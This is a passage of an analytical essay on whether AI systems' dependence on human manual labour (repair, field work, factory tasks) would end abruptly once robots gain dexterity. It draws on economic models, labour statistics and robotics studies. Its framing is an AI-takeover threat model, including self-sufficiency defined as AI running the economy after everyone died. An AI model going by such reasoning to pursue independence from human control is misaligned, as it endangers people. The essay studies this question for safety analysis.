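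Lee's own answers suggest that knowledge might not be the last obstacle. Cotra asked him about an AI that directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, but would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. An AI that can tell an untrained person how to repair a chip-making machine already has most of the knowledge it needs to do the repair itself, but it lacks a body and perhaps the feel for the job that nobody can pass on through an earpiece.

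### Who would pay for the last percent

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. For most factory tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it only needs someone to set a box of parts beside it. The company can then expand by adding more robots and more people.

The incentive to automate the remaining manual tasks can be small. If a technician who costs $80,000 a year looks after 100 machines, replacing the technician saves $800 per machine per year, which wouldn't pay for much engineering.

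*Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes one example, a robot arm on a cart that maintains machines in chip factories. Staff guide the cart to a machine and dock it, and a technician then operates the arm remotely. The arm tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber, a task in which people make errors up to 5% of the time. The manufacturer says that putting a robot at every machine would not make economic sense, so each cart serves up to 100 chambers, visiting each about once a month.

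A visit takes up to 30 minutes, while the same work by hand takes two to four times as long. For 100 chambers, the robot would cut the work from 100–200 hours a month to about 50, but a technician would still be needed.

Laboratories have an even longer list of small jobs. Nautilus reports that laboratories use 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and that manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of them because the market for each is so small. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, while an ordinary one costs $2,000. Medra wants to build one general-purpose robot that can use ordinary instruments. If ten instruments in a laboratory had the same price difference, the robot could save up to $780,000 on equipment.

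As with the valve packers, a general-purpose robot would weaken the incentive argument considerably, because the incentive problem exists partly for lack of such a robot. The problem would remain wherever the robot cost more than an occasional visit from a person.

Wages are also a poor measure of what the last workers are worth to a company. If the technician's 100 machines stop whenever the technician stays home, the technician controls the output of all of them. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) presents Samsung's plans for unstaffed chip factories as a response to this kind of bargaining power, after an expensive dispute over bonuses.

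Samsung seems willing to pay to automate even the last of the manual work in its chip factories. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”* (이호길, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the company has set up a robotics team to reduce this work. Machines already do much of the core production work, such as moving wafers, but people still maintain equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. Samsung plans to choose robot suppliers by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. The first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026).

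Samsung is also developing a humanoid robot for precise factory work and plans to show it in January 2027 (Kim, 2026, *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*). *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) describes three competitors cooperating so that factory robots from different makers can use the same chargers. These are mostly plans, and companies often miss such dates, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody will bother to automate this work.

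In the debate, Lee asked whether people were really what limited chip production. In the United States, they may soon be. *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays* (Hsiao, 2026) reports an estimate that the industry will be nearly 157,000 workers short by 2030, which could slow construction of new plants and limit output. But the shortage is of skilled workers, so it doesn't settle Lee's further question of whether factories lack manual labor or expertise.

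The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain, at the mine or the valve factory. Cotra answers in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies can take over the work of suppliers that automate too slowly. That is plausible for a few critical suppliers, but doing it for thousands would be a much bigger undertaking.

### Factories that don't need hands

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the picture of robots replacing factory workers is misleading. In *Toward deep automation*, he points out that mass production already relies mainly on chains of simple machines that each make a single motion.

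Suppose that a product takes 1,000 motions, and that a general-purpose robot costs *c* and makes one motion per second. A thousand such robots cost 1,000*c* and together finish one product per second. Now replace them with 1,000 single-motion machines, each costing a hundredth as much and working ten times as fast. The chain costs 10*c* and finishes ten products per second. Its output per unit of cost is higher by a factor of

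(10 / 10*c*) ÷ (1 / 1,000*c*) = 1,000

Designing all those machines is the hard part, and Drexler expects AI to make it much cheaper. Some irregular manual work would remain, such as assembling the unique parts of a new production line. He calls automating such work "among the most challenging and least important aspects of automation", because it is rarely needed.

Drexler's view supports the optimists about economic growth, because production could expand enormously without good robot hands, but it mostly supports those who doubt that dependence on human labor would end abruptly. If AI can design its way around most manual work, human labor would shrink factory by factory, even without a breakthrough in dexterity. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if companies redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

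But Drexler judges a task's importance by how often it comes up, and a weakest link can be a task that comes up once a year. He acknowledges in a note that his scheme would rely on human labor when needed. If specialized machines took over all the regular work, the remaining jobs would be irregular ones that require hands and improvisation, and an advance in general-purpose robots might then eliminate many of them together. So if his account is right, the amount of human labor is less likely to fall suddenly, but the last of it could still end suddenly.

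### Repairing a failed pump

A repair in a chip factory involves most of these differences at once. Many chip-making machines work in a vacuum, and their pumps often stand on a crowded floor below. If a pump starts to run hot, somebody has to find out why, decide when to stop the machine, get to the pump, replace it, and make sure the machine still produces good chips.

| What the repair needs | What this involves | Would a robot with better hands provide it? |
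|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | Disconnecting pipes, fitting seals, tightening bolts | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Telling a worn pump from a leak or a blocked exhaust | Partly, by opening the pipe to check |
| Access | Reaching the pump between pipes and other equipment | Partly, if its body fits |
| Parts | A spare pump and new seals | No, though it could fetch them from a store |
| Permission to stop the line | Weighing the wafers at risk against a sudden breakdown | No |
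| Knowledge of that machine | Knowing how it behaves after a change of pump | No |

Dexterity is only one of the six items, but the argument also assumes that AGI exists, and AGI would deal with several of the others. Diagnosis is mostly interpreting sensor readings. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) mentions an early system that predicted the deterioration of chip-making machines with 74.1% accuracy, and AGI should do considerably better. AGI could also learn how a particular machine behaves from the factory's records or, if there are none, by running test wafers.

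While people run the factory, they may insist on approving every stoppage, which could keep them involved for years after the robots are ready. This requirement would disappear if everyone died, as in Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. The AI would then only need control of the machine and good judgment about when to stop it.

Whether a robot can get into a workspace depends on its body, and in some ways robots have an advantage over people. Oitzman notes that people need heavy breathing equipment to clean certain chambers by hand.

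Parts are the hardest item because the sites that make them may also depend on manual work. The spare pump comes from a factory whose own machines break down, and that factory buys bearings and seals from other factories. A robot that can replace the pump doesn't make AI self-sufficient if people still have to grind the bearings.

The skeptics' examples do little to weaken the idea that the remaining manual tasks share a bottleneck, provided that the advance in dexterity comes with an AI that learns well. They count more against the premise that little besides dexterity would keep people in the process. Robots would have to reach every site that matters, with a suitable body and enough knowledge of the local machines, so a chip factory could lose its last technician years before the bearing factory did.

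## How much must be shared for dependence to end abruptly

AI's dependence on people would end more abruptly if machines took over the tasks it needs at closer to the same time. A small model can only illustrate this, because nobody has measured the quantities that go into it.

### Dates and lags

Let *D* be the date when machines acquire general dexterity, and let *L*(*i*) be the task-specific lag of task *i*. Machines take over the task at

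*T*(*i*) = *D* + *L*(*i*)

Suppose that dexterity arrives in 2035 and that machines take over three tasks after lags of 1, 2 and 6 years, in 2036, 2037 and 2041. If dexterity arrives in 2055 instead, the dates are 2056, 2057 and 2061. AI stops needing people when machines take over the last task, which happens 20 years later in the second case. But the gap between the second and last takeovers is four years in both cases, because changing the arrival date, *D*, moves every takeover by the same amount. Uncertainty about *D* therefore makes it uncertain when dependence will end, but not how abruptly, which depends only on the spread of the lags.

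Differences between manual tasks in precision, location and local knowledge would all appear in the model as differences in the lag *L*(*i*). The lag is negative if a special-purpose machine takes over the task before general dexterity arrives.

Now suppose that AI needs 100 tasks, and that a forecaster gives them all the same expected date. The uncertainty about each date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 years, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true date is within 10 years of the forecast. If the lags are independent of each other and of *D*, the correlation between the dates of any two tasks is the share of the variance that comes from *D*:

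ρ = Var(*D*) / [Var(*D*) + Var(*L*)]

The total variance is 10² = 100, so the standard deviation of the lags is

*s* = 10√(1 − ρ)

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the middle. The expected gap between the middle task and the last is therefore

2.51 × 10√(1 − ρ) years

With a correlation of 0.9, for example, the lags have a standard deviation of 10√0.1 = 3.2 years, and the gap is 2.51 × 3.2, or about 8 years. For 1,000 tasks, the multiplier is 3.24 instead of 2.51, which makes the gap about 10 years.

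| Correlation between dates | Standard deviation of lags (years) | Middle task to last, 100 tasks | 90th task to last, 100 tasks | Middle task to last, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 25 years | 13 years | 32 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 18 years | 9 years | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 8 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |

A moderate amount of sharing isn't enough for dependence to end abruptly. When half of the variance comes from the shared advance, the second half of the tasks still takes 18 years. For that half to take only two years, the lags would need a standard deviation of about ten months, which means a correlation of about 0.994.

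The correlation alone doesn't show how abruptly dependence would end, though. A second forecaster might expect the same lags, with a standard deviation of 3.2 years, but be much less sure when dexterity will arrive, so that *D* has a standard deviation of 30 years. This forecaster's correlation is 900/910, or almost 0.99, yet the expected gap is still 8 years. Greater uncertainty about the date raises the correlation without making the end of dependence any more abrupt.

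The results also depend on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution makes very long lags rare. Suppose instead that the lags follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long, with the same standard deviation of 3.2 years. The expected gap then rises from 8 years to 14 for 100 tasks, and from 10 years to more than 21 for 1,000. So how finely we divide the work into tasks matters a good deal if the lags have a long tail, but not much if they are roughly normal.

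Real lags probably aren't independent either. A robot that can get into one cramped pump room can probably get into others, so some of the 100 lags would be nearly the same. That would reduce the effective number of tasks and shorten the gap somewhat. But delays can add up along the supply chain if one factory has to wait for parts from another.

### A task that does not need dexterity

So far every task has been waiting for *D*. Now add one that isn't. Suppose that the power lines need a machine that can climb pylons, and that better hands would do nothing to bring that machine closer. If it arrives at date *X*, AI stops needing people at whichever date is later:

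max(*D* + largest *L*, *X*)

If dexterity arrives in 2035 and the longest lag is five years, machines will have taken over all the manual tasks that depend on dexterity by 2040. If a machine that can climb pylons arrived in 2032, dependence still ends in 2040. If it arrives in 2050, people keep climbing pylons for another ten years. The advance in dexterity ends dependence only if machines take over pylon climbing by the time they have taken over the other tasks.

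In the second case, dependence might still end suddenly in 2050, ten years after machines had taken over everything else, but the cause would be the climbing machine.

A few exceptions can matter more than the spread of the other 100 lags. If each exception independently has a 90% chance of being resolved in time, the chance that none causes a delay is 90% if there is one and about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if there are ten.

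The argument's fourth premise is that there are few such exceptions. AGI would handle most of the cognitive exceptions, so the more worrying ones are physical tasks that need an unusual body or a new kind of machine. Engineers could also remove an exception by redesigning the process, for instance by burying the cables.

### Tasks that cross to machines a few at a time

The best-known recent model of weak links leads to a gradual transition. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a continuous range of tasks, every one of which is essential. How badly a scarce task holds back the others depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, output is the strict minimum of the tasks. With two tasks and σ = ½, the formula is simple:

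output = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 10, output is 5. If *a* becomes infinite, output rises only to 10. If *a* falls to zero, so does output.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes the scarce tasks limit output more. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6. At 99% the factor would be about 7.2. Each extra bit of automation therefore adds to economic growth, but without people, output would be zero in both cases. So we can use a growth model to estimate when machines will do most of the work, but it is little help in estimating when AI could do without people.

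In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine can do it for the same cost as a worker. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 60 boxes, which is 50 cents a box. A robot that rents for $20 an hour and packs 30 boxes costs 67 cents a box, so the firm keeps the worker. When the robot improves to 40 boxes an hour, it also costs 50 cents a box, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, but its savings grow as the robot improves further. At 80 boxes an hour, the cost falls to 25 cents a box.

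Jones and Tonetti assume that only a finite number of tasks are at this point of indifference at any moment. Since the range of tasks is continuous, any finite number is a negligible share of the work. Machines therefore take over tasks gradually, and the switching itself adds nothing to productivity growth.

A general-purpose robot could break this assumption. Suppose a new robot can do packing, cabling, pump repair and a thousand other jobs, all at half the cost of a worker. All these jobs would become cheaper to do by machine in the same month, and firms would save money from the first day. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that productivity jumps initially when automation isn't smooth, but their projections don't include such a jump.

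Even then, prices would slow the change. There wouldn't be enough robots at first, so firms would bid up robot rents while displaced workers accepted lower wages, until a worker cost some firms no more than a robot. People would then leave the band of tasks only as fast as factories could build more robots.

#### The projections

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward under two assumptions about machines. If machines go on improving as they have in American business as a whole, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. These numbers are preliminary, and in January Jones and Tonetti had put the gain at 19%. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth approaches 10%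 by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. (Infinite income is a product of the mathematics. A real economy would run short of something else first.)

For each assumption, they try three endings: machines eventually take over every task, 3% of tasks stay with people permanently, or the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. With the slower machines, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So if this version is roughly right, we could learn almost nothing from economic growth about whether some share of tasks will always remain with people.

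Jones and Tonetti's transition is gradual mostly because of the curve they chose. It ranks tasks by how good machines are at them compared with people, and it slopes downward with no flat stretch where many tasks have the same rank. They fitted the curve to estimates that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The dispute about dexterity concerns the other 19%, where there are no data to fit. If most of those tasks need the same robot, the curve should have a flat stretch there, and data from before that stretch wouldn't reveal it.

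The estimates of past automation are also rough. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The strongest evidence on their side is the history of the computer, which was also a general-purpose machine. It spread through thousands of kinds of office work, yet the estimated rate of automation stayed at around 2% a year. In a May talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gave self-driving cars as another example of slow change, more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for robot cars in 2005. Still, computers needed separate software for each kind of work, and neither they nor self-driving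 cars learned new jobs the way McCluskey expects robots to.

Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of task that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Only the rewiring is clearly both manual and necessary to a population of AIs. An economy that serves people could therefore depend on human labor long after the AI industry has stopped needing it.

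#### A shared cause with a gradual result

In this model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so a faster flow of ideas brings forward the date when machines become worth using for each one. The transition is still gradual because some tasks need far more ideas than others to reach that point. A sharp threshold therefore requires the tasks to share a cause of improvement and to need about the same amount of it.

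This also limits the date-and-lag model, which treats the lags as fixed. If ideas arrived twice as fast, the dates in Jones and Tonetti's model would come earlier and closer together. An advance that gave machines dexterity and also sped up research generally, as the intelligence version of the argument predicts, might shorten the lags too.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the single stock of ideas leaves out deliberate effort to remove bottlenecks. The fewer tasks people still do, the more valuable it is to automate them, so researchers should concentrate on those tasks. This would shorten the longest lags first. For example, if the extra effort halved every lag of more than four years beyond *D*, a ten-year lag would fall to five years, while a three-year lag would not change. Coey doesn't model this, and extra effort helps only where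 money can buy a solution.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank all human work by complexity and treat the distribution of tasks along that scale as the main unknown. They prefer to measure complexity by the computation a machine needs to do the task. Walking on two legs over rough ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that limit rises at a steady exponential rate.

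If the scale of task complexity has a long tail, the frontier never reaches the end. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, about half the rate that Jones uses. If there is a maximum complexity, the frontier reaches it on a definite date. Korinek and Suh consider scenarios in which this takes 20 years and 5 years, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

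Full automation on a definite date needn't be abrupt. In both of these scenarios the number of remaining tasks falls in a straight line, so the second half takes as long as the first. The formula for the share of tasks that remain after *t* years is proportional to

(1 − *t*/*T*)^β

where *T* is the date of full automation. Korinek and Suh set β to 1. Changing β keeps the final date the same but moves the tasks along the scale. The table shows what happens with *T* = 20 years.

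| Where the tasks lie | β | Time for the first half of the tasks | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low, with a tail up to the maximum | 4 | 3 years | 17 years |
| Evenly spread, as Korinek and Suh assume | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Bunched near the maximum | ¼ | 19 years | 15 months |

If all manual tasks need about the same amount of computation, AI will become able to do them at almost the same time. Folding laundry and replacing a pump might need similar amounts, if the hard part of both is seeing, feeling and correcting errors in real time. But if some manual tasks need a thousand times more computation than others, AI will take years to progress from the least demanding to the most demanding.

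Korinek and Suh don't measure where manual tasks lie on their single scale. They note that researchers could create a separate distribution for each type of work, and they think advances in robotics make it likely that AI will affect irregular manual jobs much like cognitive ones. The climbing machine also doesn't fit easily on their scale, because it might need little computation but a body that nobody has built.

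They also simulate a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail to humans. They suggest that the tail might exist for legal or cultural reasons, and give priests and judges as examples of jobs that society might choose to keep human. Those jobs would matter to human workers, but AI could be self-sufficient without them, because it needs only the shorter list of tasks that keep the machines running.

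In this scenario wages collapse early and start to recover after about nine years, yet people remain indispensable throughout. Another of Korinek and Suh's examples shows how an abrupt fall in wages could easily be mistaken for the end of dependence. They assume ten times as much capital as labor and very little substitution between tasks. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%. At that point there are more than enough people for the remaining 9% of tasks, so their labor is cheap, but output would be zero without them.

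Finally, Korinek and Suh consider what happens when many tasks become possible to automate at once. If this happens gradually, firms can build the machines for each task as it becomes automatable. After a sudden advance, the machines don't exist yet, so people keep doing work that machines could do in principle. Suppose that 100 tasks need a million robots each, and that factories can build five million robots a year. If five tasks become automatable each year, the factories can keep up and finish in 20 years. If all 100 become automatable at once, the factories still need 20 years to build the 100 million robots. A shared breakthrough would end dependence sooner only if the factories expanded. In Korinek and Suh's model, investors have a strong reason to expand them, because the new machines earn unusually high returns while they are scarce.

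## How much of the remaining work needs skilled hands

The argument's first premise is that most tasks that still need people are manual. Published figures for the share of work that needs hands range from a third to nearly 100%. The lowest figure, from Binder's 2026 analysis, is also the most relevant, because Binder counts only the work that an industry of machines would need to sustain itself and grow.

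### The jobs that a self-reproducing industry needs

An economy that existed only to build and run machines would need few waiters or schoolteachers. To find out which workers it would need, Binder starts with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, might record the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

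In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series that explains the method, Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that all output goes back into production. The output of each good then has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

Suppose that an economy makes only one good. Each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of the good, requires 5 cents of replacements, and depends on 90 cents' worth of equipment. To grow at a rate *g*, the economy has to add 0.90*g* dollars of equipment for each dollar of output, so

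1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.90*g*

and *g* is 0.5, or 50% a year. With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning gives a maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. Consumer goods and most services nearly vanish from this mix. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Binder then looks at who does the work in these industries today. Since machinery has about 16 times its present share of output, Binder weights the people who make it roughly 16 times as heavily as in the actual workforce. The resulting list of occupations, which Binder calls the core, consists mostly of heavy-industry trades.

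### From occupations to tasks

A list of occupations doesn't show how much of the work is manual, because a machinist, for example, also fills in forms. To find the manual share, Binder uses O*NET, the US database of job tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, version 27.2 covers 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities".

Binder weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. If 300 welders and 100 inspectors all check finished joints, that activity has a weight of 400. If 100 planners schedule deliveries, scheduling has a weight of 100. Binder then classifies the activities by what it would take to automate them:

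| What the activity requires | Share of the core's work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the activity is no longer needed | about 53% | Routine data collection, paperwork, coordination |
| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving a vehicle, running a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Fitting, wiring, loading |

Binder says only that the first group is more than half, and the 53% comes from subtracting the other three groups from the total. AGI could by definition do the work in this first group, except for the part that an automated economy would no longer need.

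Binder expects the next two groups to be fairly easy as well. A crane operator supplies perception and control signals, which an AI could supply if engineers added sensors. Even the hardest machines take people at most several thousand hours to master. For perception, engineers could put sensors where workers now take readings, or send a cheap drone or four-legged robot around the site.

Whether the first premise is true depends on how much of the core's work AGI has taken over. Today most of that work is not manual. Once AGI has taken over the first group of tasks, 47% of the work remains, and 70% of that (33/47) is manual. If machine operation and perception are automated too, nearly all the remaining work is manual.

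But manual work isn't necessarily skilled. The last group includes movement as well as dexterity, so it presumably covers workers who carry boxes across a yard. A third is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of work that needs skilled hands.

### Why maintenance and repair matter most

Binder ranks occupations by how much manual work they contribute, multiplying the number of workers in each by the fraction of its tasks that are manual. The top 15 account for 56% of the manual work. Binder divides the manual work into three classes, and multiplying their shares by 33% gives each one's share of all the core's labor:

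| Class | Share of manual work | Share of all the core's labor |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | about 50% | 0.50 × 33% = 16.5% |
| Field work | 32% | 0.32 × 33% = 10.6% |
| Maintenance and repair | 18% | 0.18 × 33% = 5.9% |

Factory work fits the argument's second premise badly, because engineers can arrange a factory for machines and can often remove the need for dexterity by bringing each part to the machine in the same position. Field work happens outdoors, in settings that nobody controls, but Binder thinks much of the construction work that people still do by hand is coarse and heavy, and that building suitable machines for it would be ordinary engineering.

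Maintenance and repair fit the premise best. Breakdowns are irregular, the technician has to work around whatever is already there, and the job often requires dexterity in a cramped space.

Data on working conditions support this division. In the US Occupational Requirements Survey, employers report what their jobs demand. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). The last two columns show the share of workers who do each activity for between 2% and a third of the workday.

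| Occupations | Work outdoors | Low postures, such as crouching | Reaching overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| Production | 13% | 48% | 27% |
| Construction and extraction | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 78% | 78% | 67% |

Repair workers spend time outdoors nearly as often as builders do, and more of them have to crouch and reach overhead. These figures cover the whole economy, including people who fix cars and home appliances, but industrial technicians' working conditions are probably not much more comfortable.

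Repair accounts for only 6% of labor, but production would soon fail without it, whereas existing factories would keep running, at least for a while, if people stopped building new ones. Suppose 3% of a factory's machines break down each month and nobody fixes them. Nearly half would still be working after two years. But if each product has to pass through 20 machines in turn, the chance that all 20 still work is about 54% after one month (0.97²⁰) and 16% after three.

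If the core employed 50 million workers, six percent would equal 3 million full-time jobs. The number of people on call could be much higher, since one technician can't cover a hundred distant mines.

If specialized machines took over the regular work first, as Drexler expects, an advance in dexterity might remove only this last 6% of the labor. That would still end AI's dependence on people if AI needed them for nothing else.

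The 6% is approximate. Factory workers spend some of their time fixing machines, which Binder counts as factory work, while much of maintenance staff's work is routine servicing that would be easier to automate. Companies can make repairs simpler by replacing a whole module and fixing it later on a workbench, as airlines and data centers already do, though someone still has to reach the machine and make the swap.

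Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of the tasks, mainly those that workers do by feel or that involve floppy materials such as cables. If so, those tasks probably make up a large part of the repair work or a small part of everything else.

### Why other figures are so much higher

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026) reports that more than 99.5% of American workers had jobs that required "gross manipulation" in 2025. This figure is weaker support for the first premise than it seems, because the term also covers simple uses of the hands. The Bureau's *Gross and fine manipulation* defines it as seizing, holding, grasping, turning or otherwise working with the hands. Its examples include a teacher using a board eraser and a graphic designer using a computer mouse.

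In 2024, more than 99.5% of workers had jobs that required fine manipulation, which means working mainly with the fingers and included typing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left out ordinary keyboards in the previous year's edition, but the share was still 98.8%, partly because it counted handwriting.

The amount of time people spend using their fingers is not much more informative. Fine manipulation takes up between 2% and a third of the day for 28% of office workers, compared with 72% of repair workers. The office figure is lower probably because most office workers type for more than a third of the day, which puts them in a higher category.

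Geordie Rose, a co-founder of the humanoid robot company Sanctuary AI, gives a similar number in *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. He writes that 98.6% of all work requires such precise hand dexterity that conventional robots can't assist with it, but he gives no source or method. The figure is close to the government's 98.8%, so it may come from an earlier edition of the same survey. If so, it counts people who use their fingers at all, and can't be used to work out how many of them need more dexterity than a robot has. The claim also seems odd because robots already do a good deal of welding and moving of goods.

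One workplace can produce all of these figures. Suppose a firm employs ten technicians, each with ten tasks. Three of each technician's tasks are manual, and one of those three requires skilled handling in a cramped place. Then 100% of the jobs involve manual work, 30% of the tasks are manual, and 10% of the tasks need dexterity that robots lack.

| Source | What it counts | Which work | What qualifies | Result |
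|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Workers | Whole US economy | Any work with the hands | Over 99.5% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023 | Workers | Whole US economy | Any work with the fingers, except on ordinary keyboards | 98.8% |
| Sanctuary AI | "All work" | Not stated | Dexterity beyond conventional robots | 98.6% |
| Binder | Tasks, weighted by workers | Industrial core | Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |
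| Binder | Tasks, weighted by workers | Industrial core | The manual part of maintenance and repair | 6% |

Binder finds that about half of the core's work needs no body, yet telework was available to only 14.7% of workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*. The same distinction between jobs and tasks explains the gap. A plant technician may spend half the day on records and scheduling but still has to come in for the other half. AGI could take over the records and scheduling, and the plant would still need the technician.

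### Earlier attempts to list what machines lack

The idea that a few abilities hold back automation predates robot foundation models. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each US occupation. Three of the bottlenecks they identified using O*NET ratings were physical: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and the need to work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.

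This is close to what the second premise calls dexterity in unstructured settings. Frey and Osborne also listed creative and social abilities, such as originality and persuasion, as bottlenecks. AI has since advanced much further on originality than on working in cramped spaces, so their manual bottlenecks have lasted better than some of the others. But they chose the list partly by judgment, and an occupation that needs finger dexterity may also have other obstacles to automation.

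In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) split the missing abilities more finely. They divided robotics into 16 capabilities, four of which concern manipulation: grasping, moving an object within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or otherwise difficult objects. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score is an average of these ratings, weighted toward the abilities that matter most in the job.

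The 20 highest-scoring occupations include pile-driver operators, hand sewers, tree fallers and airline pilots. Robots might take over the physical work of both pilots and hand sewers, but better robot fingers would help much more with the sewing.

When Sartor and colleagues removed any one capability from the calculation, the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This doesn't rule out a shared bottleneck, because the score is an average, and a real job may be impossible without one particular capability. A robot that sees perfectly but can't use its fingers might have a fairly high average and still be unable to sew.

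Removing all four manipulation capabilities together had 2.5 times the combined effect of removing each one separately. Occupations that need one of these capabilities apparently tend to need the others, so the index changes little when only one is removed. This doesn't show whether a robot that acquired one capability would learn the others more easily. Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on where automation could affect work, because the scores don't account for what current robots can do or what they cost.

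### What the databases miss

O*NET describes tasks as people do them now, which can make automation look harder than it is. For example, electricians thread wire through conduits in buildings designed for electricians, but Binder points out that this task would disappear if engineers laid out the cable runs for machines. Such redesign would do little for existing power stations and factories, which AI would depend on until it had replaced them.

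The database can also make automation look easier than it is, because it leaves out work that hardly exists yet. Suppose AI depended on the labor of 100 million robots, and each needed 20 hours of skilled repair a year. That would be 2 billion hours, or a million full-time jobs, almost none of which would appear in today's statistics. Robots might do these repairs themselves, but only if they were dexterous enough.

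Another problem is that Binder's core belongs to an economy growing as fast as possible, which requires an enormous amount of construction and machine-building. A slower-growing AI economy would need much less of both but would still have to repair what it had. If slower growth halved all the other work and left repair unchanged, repair would rise from 6% of the labor to 6/(6 + 47), or about 11%. So repair, the work that matters most for self-sufficiency, may take a larger share of the labor than Binder's figure suggests.

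Broad categories also hide the hard cases. O*NET has about nine tasks for every detailed work activity, and even a single task can vary widely. Repairing a pump might mean changing a seal on a workbench or reaching behind a hot pipe to free a rusted bolt. Binder acknowledges that the construction analysis doesn't grade every task by how close machines are to doing it, as a rigorous one would. For repairs, Binder found it hard even to judge whether existing machines could do every instance of a task.

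Input-output tables are even coarser, since they group millions of products into about 400 industries. If a person had to finish one essential bearing by hand, that work would be far too small to change any of the percentages.

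## Whether manual skill transfers from one task to another

Counting manual tasks doesn't show whether a machine that learned some of them would learn the rest more easily. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how manual abilities relate to one another in people. The evidence on general-purpose robots is only a few years old, and much of it comes from companies that sell the models they test.

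### Manual abilities in people

The psychologist Edwin Fleishman gave US Air Force trainees dozens of tests, such as putting pegs into holes, and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. In *Dimensional Analysis of Psychomotor Abilities* (1954) and later studies, he found that finger dexterity, manual dexterity (handling larger objects with the whole hand), steadiness and aiming were largely separate abilities rather than a single talent for working with the hands. Someone with steady hands might still be slow with small screws. O*NET's list of abilities is descended from this work, so it rates finger and manual dexterity separately.

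This doesn't rule out a shared bottleneck, because the method detects only abilities on which people differ. Presumably every trainee could pick up a peg without dropping or crushing it, so that skill didn't affect anyone's ranking. Most of the skills that robots lack are ones that all the trainees had.

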